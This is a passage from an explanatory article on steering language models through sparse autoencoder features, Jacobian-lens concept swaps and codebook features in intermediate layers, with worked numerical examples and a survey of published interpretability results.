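# Steering language models with sparse autoencoder and codebook features from intermediate layers

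## What is a feature, and how is one turned up or down?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that are nearly unreadable in raw form. Dictionary methods rewrite each list as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands or millions. Many features match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in code. In steering, researchers turn a feature up or down while the model runs and see whether the output changes to match the feature's meaning.

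The most common kind of dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a model that has already been trained. Codebook features, the other kind, become part of the model through further training. Most steering experiments with SAEs edit the model at one layer, usually near the middle.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 26 of them in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. To write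 a sentence, it picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block carries information from each token position only to later ones. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of two sentences that both begin "The bar", where one goes on to mention closing time and the other metal. The vector at "bar" must be the same in both, because no information from the later words can reach it. The MLP block works on each position separately, and people usually call its internal units the model's neurons.

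*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each block as reading from a running vector, called the residual stream, through a linear map and then adding its result to that vector rather than overwriting it. At any layer, the stream equals the token's original vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added. A researcher can therefore add a vector to the stream much as the model's own blocks do, and the addition stays for all later layers to read unless one of them cancels it.

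Models differ in their number of layers, so the same layer number can be early in one model and late in another. Depth is a layer's position as a percentage of its model's layers, so the thirteenth of 26 layers is at 50% depth. Many papers count from zero and call that layer "layer 12". The middle layers are those from roughly one third to two thirds of the way through the model.

### Why directions and not neurons

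Many neurons are hard to use for steering because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Turning it up would presumably push the model towards all four.

Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even harder to interpret, because they have no special status. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves identically. There is therefore no particular reason for any one coordinate to mean anything.

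Dictionary methods rest on two hypotheses about how models represent concepts. According to the first, the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. When several concepts are present, their vectors add. The best-known evidence comes from word-vector models that predate transformers, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

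According to the superposition hypothesis, a network could represent many more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number at almost right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, each active feature looks a little like several others, which is called interference.

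Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between features, if the features are rare enough. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in this pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. These faint false readings do little harm if neighbouring features are rarely active together,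 and a nonlinear step can filter them out.

These were toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results carry over to real ones. But the proportions of a real transformer make some crowding likely. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream has to carry the results of 100 earlier neurons per dimension. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the expected ordering for such a network: far fewer features are active at any moment than there are neurons, there are far fewer neurons than features, and there are far fewer features than patterns they can form. Both hypotheses remain contested.

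Rarity also makes it feasible to find the directions. Recovering a long list of feature values from a shorter vector is impossible in general, since many lists would produce the same vector, but it often becomes possible if nearly all the values are zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore looks for a set of directions such that a weighted sum of a few of them rebuilds each activation vector. Mathematicians had studied this problem for decades as sparse dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues arrived at the same method at about the same time as the 2023 paper.

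### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. Write *x* for the residual-stream vector at one token. The encoder turns *x* into a list of feature activations, one number per feature:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder rebuilds an approximation of *x* from that list:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training sets the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the biases $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$, and the vectors $d_i$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the activations to zero. The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature *i*. It is what the feature adds to the reconstruction per unit of activation, and people use it for steering. The encoder also has a vector for each feature, but that vector only has to detect the feature. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that a vector can detect a feature well without representing it cleanly, so they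 take the decoder vector as the feature itself.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{sparsity penalty on } f(x))$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The penalty raises the loss when the SAE uses many features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Without this penalty or a similar constraint, a dictionary with more features than dimensions could reconstruct *x* perfectly while spreading it over hundreds of features with no clear meaning.

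SAE designs differ mainly in how they apply the pressure:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty, the original recipe, sets negative activations to zero and charges for the sum of the rest.
- TopK keeps the *K* largest activations at each token and sets all others to zero.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes whatever falls below it, and charges for the number of active features (an L0 penalty), so that the number can vary from token to token.

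An L1 penalty removes small activations but also shrinks the ones that survive. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, see it as an advantage of TopK and JumpReLU that they largely separate which features are active from how strongly they are active. With L1, the SAE could also lower the penalty without changing its output, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each direction at length one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, let the lengths vary and multiplied each activation by the length of its direction when computing the penalty.

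One dictionary in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection from the team behind the Qwen models, takes a stream of 4,096 numbers as input and has about 65,000 features, 50 of which can be active at each token.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether features are just neurons under another name, using Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They took a random subset of features from a dictionary of about a million and compared each one's activations with those of every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They also had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict from each explanation where the unit would fire. On average, the predictions were significantly more accurate for features. Later work has narrowed the gap, at least for MLP blocks. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly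 as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that MLP units are almost as easy to interpret as learned features, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds many neurons "in disguise" among the features of transcoders, which are dictionaries that imitate the computation of an MLP block. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, so the case for a learned dictionary is stronger there.

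### Clamping a feature and adding a direction

There are two usual ways to turn a feature up or down. Clamping fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value *c*, whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues did it as follows, at every token position:

1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and take the residual-stream vector *x*.
2. Encode *x*, decode it again, and record the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
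3. Replace the activation of feature *i* with *c*, leave all other activations alone, and decode.
4. Add *e* back to the result and let the remaining layers run on it.

The other edit skips the encoder and adds $\alpha$ times the decoder direction $d_f$ of feature *f* to the model's vector *h*. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d_f$. A negative $\alpha$ moves *h* in the opposite direction.

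The two are more alike than they look. In clamping, everything that the SAE computes about the *other* features gets subtracted in step 2 and added back in step 4, as does the decoder bias. What remains is

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

which is an addition whose size depends on how active the feature already was.

A small example makes this concrete. Take a stream of only three numbers and a dictionary of two features with zero biases. The feature for French text has direction $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, and the feature for bridges has direction $d_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$. At some token the stream holds $x = (2, 1, 0)$, and the encoder returns 1.8 for French and 0.5 for bridges. The decoder then gives

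$$\hat{x} = 1.8\,d_1 + 0.5\,d_2 = (1.8,\ 0.3,\ 0.4)$$

and the error is $e = (0.2,\ 0.7,\ -0.4)$. Now clamp bridges to 5. The decoder's output becomes $1.8\,d_1 + 5\,d_2 = (1.8,\ 3,\ 4)$, and adding the error back gives $(2,\ 3.7,\ 3.6)$. The direct route leads to the same place. The clamp raised bridges by 4.5, and $x + 4.5\,d_2 = (2, 1, 0) + (0, 2.7, 3.6) = (2,\ 3.7,\ 3.6)$.

The two edits give different results at the next token. Suppose the bridges feature is already at 8 there because the text mentions a bridge. Clamping it to 5 lowers it by 3, whereas adding a fixed 4.5 raises it to 12.5. Clamping a feature to zero removes its contribution wherever it is active and changes nothing where it is absent. No fixed addition can do that, because subtracting enough to cancel the feature at one token will push it below zero at tokens where it is weaker.

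Without step 4, the model continues from $(1.8,\ 3,\ 4)$ instead of $(2,\ 3.7,\ 3.6)$, so the first number drops even though nobody changed the French feature. Clamping bridges to 0.5, the value it already has, should leave *x* unchanged, and it does when the error is restored. Without the error, the model receives $(1.8,\ 0.3,\ 0.4)$. The second number has lost 70% of its value, and the third has risen from 0 to 0.4. A better encoder would not help much, because no mixture of these two directions reaches *x*. Even the best possible activations for this *x*, 2 and 0.6, give $(2,\ 0.36,\ 0.48)$.

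In real dictionaries, the reconstruction error is large enough to matter. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations of their one-layer model with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's predictions worsened 21% as much as they would have if the MLP had been deleted. The reconstructions of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained. When Lieberum and colleagues swapped in reconstructions at different places in a model, replacing the residual stream consistently harmed prediction most, even though the reconstructions fitted about equally well everywhere. They attribute this to the stream being the only channel through which earlier layers reach later ones, whereas one block's output is a small part of the stream.

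Restoring the error has a drawback when the aim is to remove a concept. If the dictionary captured only part of the concept, the rest is in the error and stays in the model's activations.

Steering strength is the size of the edit. Different groups measure it in different units, so strengths from different papers can't be compared directly. Templeton and colleagues expressed the clamped value as a multiple of the feature's highest observed activation on the SAE's training text, and typically tried multiples from −10 to 10. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features to raw values between 100 and 575.

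### How a feature gets its name

Training produces numbered features without names. The oldest way to name one is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and look for what they share. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 for each feature they discuss. There are too many features for people to read all the passages, so a language model does most of the reading. *Qwen-Scope* describes the usual procedure, in which a stronger model receives the top passages and writes a short description of the common pattern. A model can also grade how well a description fits. Claude 3 Opus scored passages from 0 (the description has nothing to do with the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature). For the handful of features graded this way, strong activations fitted their labels well, and weak ones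 fitted less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds faintly to other landmarks, so its label describes only its strongest activations.

To find a feature for a given concept, it works better to compare texts that show the concept with texts that do not, and rank features by the difference in their average activation. Jørgensen and Hansen use human labels on a larger scale. They treat each feature as a crude classifier of posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and label it with the user-written tag it predicts best.

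All of these methods describe what activates a feature. A feature could respond reliably to bridges yet have no effect on what the model does afterwards. Templeton and colleagues raise this possibility and give it as a reason for steering experiments. Good scores for automated labels are not strong evidence about the model either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores fail to separate a trained transformer from one with random weights. Human readers may be better at telling the two apart. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a copy of their model with shuffled weights and could make little sense of the resulting features, apart from many that fired on one specific token.

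A feature's decoder direction gives another clue, this time to how the feature affects the model's output. The logit lens takes the output matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer and applies it directly to a vector from an earlier layer. This gives each token a logit, which is the score a token gets before the model converts scores to probabilities. Used on the residual stream, the lens shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. A decoder direction can be multiplied by the same matrix to list the tokens that the feature promotes. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature active on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, also raises the scores of base64 tokens.

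The lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end, which is not always true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens gave no plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributed part of the difficulty to drift in how features are represented from layer to layer. The lens also leaves out whatever later layers do with a feature. A one-layer model has no later layers, but for a feature at 50% depth, the lens leaves out half the model.

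### The open dictionaries

Training dictionaries for a whole model takes a lot of computing power and storage. To build Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (over 20 million gigabytes) of activations. Most researchers therefore work with a few public collections. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) followed within months with a set for Meta's Llama, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) later did the same for the Gemma 3 models. The website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive browser for Gemma Scope, with labels for many of its features.

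| Collection | Models | Layers covered | SAE type | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | all | JumpReLU | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | 10, 22 and 34 of 46 | JumpReLU | 131,000 |
| Llama Scope, He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | all | modified TopK | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | all | JumpReLU | 16,000 to 1 million |
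| *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | all | TopK | 32,000 to 128,000 |

Some layers have a wider choice of dictionaries than others. Gemma Scope has million-feature dictionaries only at layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model, which are at roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of each model's depth. Gemma Scope 2 has its widest choice at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% depth, which are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the largest Gemma 3 model.

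Chat models are also less well covered, because most of these dictionaries come from base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Gemma Scope includes dictionaries for the instruction-tuned 9B model at three layers, and *Qwen-Scope* includes them for one of its seven models. Gemma Scope 2 includes them for every model it covers. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet come from a finished chat model, but the model is proprietary, and the dictionaries cover only one layer, halfway up.

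## Why expect high-level concepts in the middle layers?

Anthropic chose a layer halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which reflects a common argument. The first layers mostly represent which words are in the input, and the last layers prepare the prediction of the next word, so abstract content, such as the topic of a passage or the mood of its writer, should be strongest somewhere in between. Many later layers can also act on an edit made there, whereas an edit just before the output can do little more than make certain words more likely.

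The argument's claims about the first and last layers follow almost directly from the architecture, since the model starts from each token's own vector and finishes with scores for the next token. But the architecture does not determine how soon the layers stop mainly representing the input words, how late they start mainly representing the output words, or what the model computes in between.

### Comparing layers on practical tasks

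Search and document-sorting tools often use a language model to turn a text into a single vector, called an embedding, which is conventionally taken from the last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer on 32 benchmark tasks that involve classifying texts, grouping similar ones or ranking them. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which reads text in both directions; and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The gain was 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

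Part of this gain comes from picking the best of many layers, which can hardly score below the last one. But that would not explain why the best layer tends to be near the middle.

Skean and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers have discarded low-level noise while keeping most of the useful information. One of their measures is an entropy. Put the token vectors of one prompt into the rows of a matrix $Z$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, which measure how much of the vectors' total size lies along each independent direction. With $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, the entropy is

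$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy of a layer's representations is low when a few directions dominate. In models that predict the next token, entropy drops markedly in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues call a compression valley. The change is milder in BERT.

### The abstraction phase

Good embedding scores are weak evidence of what the middle-layer vectors contain. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) examined these vectors more directly in five models: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. Each has about 7 or 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. They ran 20-token passages through the models, 10,000 at a time, and kept the last token's vector at every layer. For each layer, they estimated the vectors' intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent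 ways in which neighbouring vectors differ. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of two.

The estimate uses the distances between neighbouring points. In *d* dimensions, the number of points within a distance *r* grows as $r^d$, so a point's 20th-nearest neighbour is about $2^{1/d}$ times as far away as its 10th-nearest. That ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten.

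The intrinsic dimension was in the tens at most layers, far below 4,096, but all five models had a peak where it was clearly higher. In four of them, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, or roughly 20% to 60% depth. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23, or 53% to 72% depth. Shuffling the words of the text greatly reduced the peak, and untrained models had none, so the peak seems to depend on learned language processing.

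A peak in dimension can coexist with the compression valley because the two measurements compare different sets of tokens. The entropy describes how the tokens of one prompt spread out, while Cheng and colleagues measured dimension across the final tokens of thousands of different passages. A model could make the tokens within a passage more alike while distinguishing between passages in more ways.

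Cheng and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers that recover a particular fact from a layer's vectors. Sentence length and the presence of particular words became harder to recover as the phase began. Three other probes tested whether a sentence was grammatical, whether it made sense, and whether it described two events in a plausible order. These probes, along with classifiers for film review sentiment and toxic comments, reached or came close to their best accuracy during the phase. After the phase, particular words became easier to recover again, probably because the model was preparing its output.

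These results support only part of the original argument. Surface information fades and later returns, as expected, but abstract information does not peak and then disappear. Most of the grammar and meaning probes stayed near their best accuracy through the last layer. Last-layer embeddings may do worse in Skean and colleagues' tests because grouping and ranking depend on overall distances between vectors, which output-related content can dominate. A trained probe, by contrast, can pick out a small component and ignore the rest.

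Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, next-token prediction tended to be better when the phase started earlier (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the phase and prediction error). Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model that finishes its analysis early has more layers in which to use it. The same reasoning would favor leaving layers after an edit. With only five models, other differences between them could also explain the correlation.

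### Features shared across languages

If a feature represents a concept and not a word, it should respond to the concept in any language. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced features through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Anthropic reports that when it asked the model for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

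*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that languages converged on a shared representation in the middle layers of the models studied, whether or not English dominated the training text. A cross-layer transcoder is a dictionary whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later ones. The early and late layers were more tied to particular words. Tokenizers built mainly around English break other languages into more fragments, so the early layers had to specialise in reassembling words. Weak features in the late layers explained some of the failures in languages other than English.

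### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens, which applies the output matrix directly to an intermediate vector, often gives nonsense in earlier layers. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method starts with a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, which describes how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would alter the stream at the end of the model. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector.

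The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, so the method averages it:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{passages},\; u \ge t}\; \frac{\partial y_u}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual-stream vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $y_u$ is the final vector at position $u$, which is either the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each and yields one matrix per layer. To inspect a vector, one multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual output steps:

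$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

$W_U$ is the output matrix, "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result ranks the words that this vector tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text.

A stream of two numbers shows what the correction does. Suppose that at the end of the model $(1, 0)$ stands for "table" and $(0, 1)$ for "spider". Halfway up, however, the model represents "spider" as $(1, 0)$, and the later layers exchange the two numbers. The logit lens would wrongly give "table" for the halfway vector. The Jacobian of the exchange is

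$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, so the J-lens gives "spider". The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, meaning that later layers change nothing. This is nearly true close to the output, and there the two lenses agree.

Averaging also reduces effects that are specific to a few texts. In a question about how many legs a spider has, strengthening the spider direction also makes "eight" more likely. In most other texts it doesn't, so the average keeps the direction's general link to the word "spider" and mostly removes its link to "eight".

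*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt refers to the animal that spins webs and ends just before saying what it has. With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, followed by words for body parts. The tuned lens, which learns a separate translation at each layer to match the model's final prediction, has a different weakness. Gurnee and colleagues tested a question that required identifying Mars to reach the answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

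### Where the lens finds concepts

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the lens gave mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, it showed abstract concepts that often appeared in neither the input nor the next word. In the last few layers, it showed the word the model was about to write.

One experiment shows the later transition. The researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". Partway through that word, the lens showed "orange", "lemon" and "fruit" over a range of layers, although none of them appeared in the copied text. In the final layers it showed "edly", the rest of "crookedly".

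Two statistics show the same division. Agreement between the lens and the actual next token was near zero in most early layers, rose slowly through the middle layers and jumped at the end. The tendency of neighbouring tokens to share the same top concept was near chance in the early layers, highest in the middle and low again at the end.

Both statistics depend on the lens, so the lack of signal in the first third of the layers could be an artifact of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test without it. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of the input vectors for two countries, and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly with the blend. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This suggests that the model's processing does change around that depth,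 although it does not show that earlier layers contain no concepts.

The band from 38% to 92% covers more than half the model and extends well beyond its middle third. Cheng and colleagues place the start of abstract processing earlier, often near 20% depth. Together, these findings are a good reason to avoid the two ends of a model, but not a reason to choose 50% depth in particular.

Depth also matters within the band. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 first ranked top in the lens at around 71% depth. The next result, 42, did so about eight percentage points deeper, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Changing the 21 after the model has used it to compute 42 would presumably have little effect.

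### Swapping one concept for another

The lens has one vector per token at each layer, and researchers can use these vectors for steering just as they use decoder directions. Gurnee and colleagues mostly swapped two concepts. Let $v_s$ be the vector for the original concept and $v_t$ the vector for its replacement. They find the coordinates $c_s$ and $c_t$ that best describe the activation in terms of these two vectors, and exchange them. The edit simplifies to

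$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

Like clamping, this is an addition whose size depends on what is already present.

On a question about how many legs the web-spinning animal has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, though neither word was in the prompt. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the lens also showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate fact, the swap produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

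Swapping the vector for "spider" might change the answer directly because the vector contains a trace of "eight". To check, the researchers swapped intermediate concepts and final answers over different ranges of layers. The intermediate swaps took effect a median of about 17% earlier than the answer swaps. This fits the model first identifying the animal and then looking up how many legs it has, and it is the best evidence here that later layers act on an edited concept.

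Another test checked whether the same swap would work for different questions. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match China. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. These swaps covered every token position and a band of layers, so they don't show that an edit at one layer would be enough.

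Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of an activation this kind of content accounts for. They define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be built by adding together positive amounts of a few J-lens directions. It is not a separate location in the network. They allow up to 25 directions at once, and the J-space part never explains more than 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explain. Yet it has a large effect on the model's answers. For 90 questions with an unstated step, they built a vector for the hidden concept from average activations, without the lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part, which typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, redirected the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original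 values, swapping the remainder redirected the answer in 6% of trials.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the same analysis to SAE features, passing each feature's decoder direction through the lens and checking whether it pointed sharply to a few words. After they excluded features that merely prompt the next token, about 15% of the dictionary passed at best. Features that failed included one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for section headings in academic papers. By this test, most features in a dictionary from the middle of a model are still poor candidates for high-level steering.

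### How far to trust the lens

The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues also could not interpret some of the readouts.

In commentary invited by Anthropic, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and their colleagues discuss whether Claude has a conscious global workspace, but the steering results don't depend on the answer. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who focuses on the method, finds the swaps of hidden steps persuasive. He regards the lens as a rough approximation to the model's working memory, more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He thinks its errors matter more for editing than for reading, because an edit may remove only part of a concept while adding unrelated material. He also notes that most of its measured advantage over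 the logit lens comes from including later tokens. A version limited to the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens, so the correction for changing coordinates may matter less than the lens's name suggests.

Nanda's group reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens built from 25 passages. On some of the group's prompts, however, swapping the hidden step worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the order of the steps is less clear for those prompts.

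A separate replication on two much older models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, failed. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at ranking the model's own next token at all 11 layers tested in the small model and 22 of 23 in the medium one, and using more text to build the lens did not help. This is limited evidence against the J-lens, because in Claude it was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token but the best at finding hidden steps. Its failure on GPT-2 to predict tokens up to five positions ahead is stronger evidence, since it is designed to take later tokens into account. But the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the replication did not test hidden steps. It remains unknown whether small models have a comparable band of concepts.

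### Information a model holds but does not use

A probe shows that information is present at a layer, but not that the model uses it there, because a classifier can detect information that no later layer uses. The J-lens starts from effects on the output, so it should be less prone to this problem, but it is still subject to it.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, they asked the model to name the language, to answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), to continue the text, or to say whether the passage changed language partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks. They then swapped Spanish for French. The model now named French as the language and Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as the author. But it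 still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text.

The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When it continued a passage with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its own lines in about the right place, yet no line lengths appeared in the lens. Swapping every length in the forties for one in the sixties left the line breaks unchanged. When the researchers asked the model for the length directly, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had the information in both cases but used a different representation of it for each task.

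The Spanish result is the bigger problem for steering. A researcher trying to make the model write in French could find "Spanish" clearly readable in the middle layers, replace it there with "French", and still get Spanish. The embedding scores of Skean and colleagues and the probes of Cheng and colleagues measure only what can be read from a layer, so good results at a layer do not show that it is a good place to edit.

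## How do codebook features control a model?

Codebook features change the model itself, which reduces the uncertainty about which information later layers use. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added dictionaries of vectors, called codebooks, at many points in transformers and then trained the models further. Each chosen component can pass on only the sum of a few vectors, called codes, from its codebook. Later layers can still ignore a code, but they receive nothing else from that component.

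### From an activation to a few codes

Take the activation vector *a* that one component of the model outputs at one token. Its codebook holds *C* codes, 10,000 by default, and processes *a* in three steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between *a* and every code $c_i$, which depends on the angle between the two vectors and not on their lengths:

$$\text{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}$$

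2. Find the set *S* of the *k* codes with the highest similarity.
3. Discard *a* and pass on the sum of those codes:

$$\hat{a} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

The sum is unweighted, so each code is either present at its full length or absent. Typically, *k* is less than 1% of the number of codes in the codebook.

Suppose a component outputs two numbers and has three codes: weather at (2, 0), war at (0, 2) and football at (−1, 1). With *k* = 2, the activation (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6 to weather, 0.8 to war and 0.14 to football, so the component passes on (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2). It would pass on the same vector for (4, 3) or (30, 40), because the same two codes are the most similar. To steer towards football, a researcher can replace only weather, the less similar of the two active codes, with football, which gives (−1, 3). Replacing both codes with football gives (−2, 2).

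Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks in attention blocks and MLP blocks. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel, and each head can have its own codebook, just before the linear map that writes the head's result into the residual stream. An MLP block can have a codebook on its output, just before the block adds that output to the stream. In both positions, the codebook limits what one component can add to the stream, but the stream still carries forward whatever earlier components wrote.

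Each codebook still tightly limits the information that passes through it. A choice of 8 codes out of 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits, while a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each holds 16,384. Tamkin and colleagues' larger language model has 16 heads per layer, each with a codebook, so the heads of one layer can together pass on up to 1,456 bits, about an eleventh of the full vector's 16,384. In a summary for the research organisation FAR AI, they describe the reduction as more than a hundredfold, but that figure compares a single codebook with a full-width vector.

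### Retraining the model around its codebooks

Training starts from a model that can already predict text and minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\text{MSE}\big(\hat{a},\ \text{sg}(a)\big)$$

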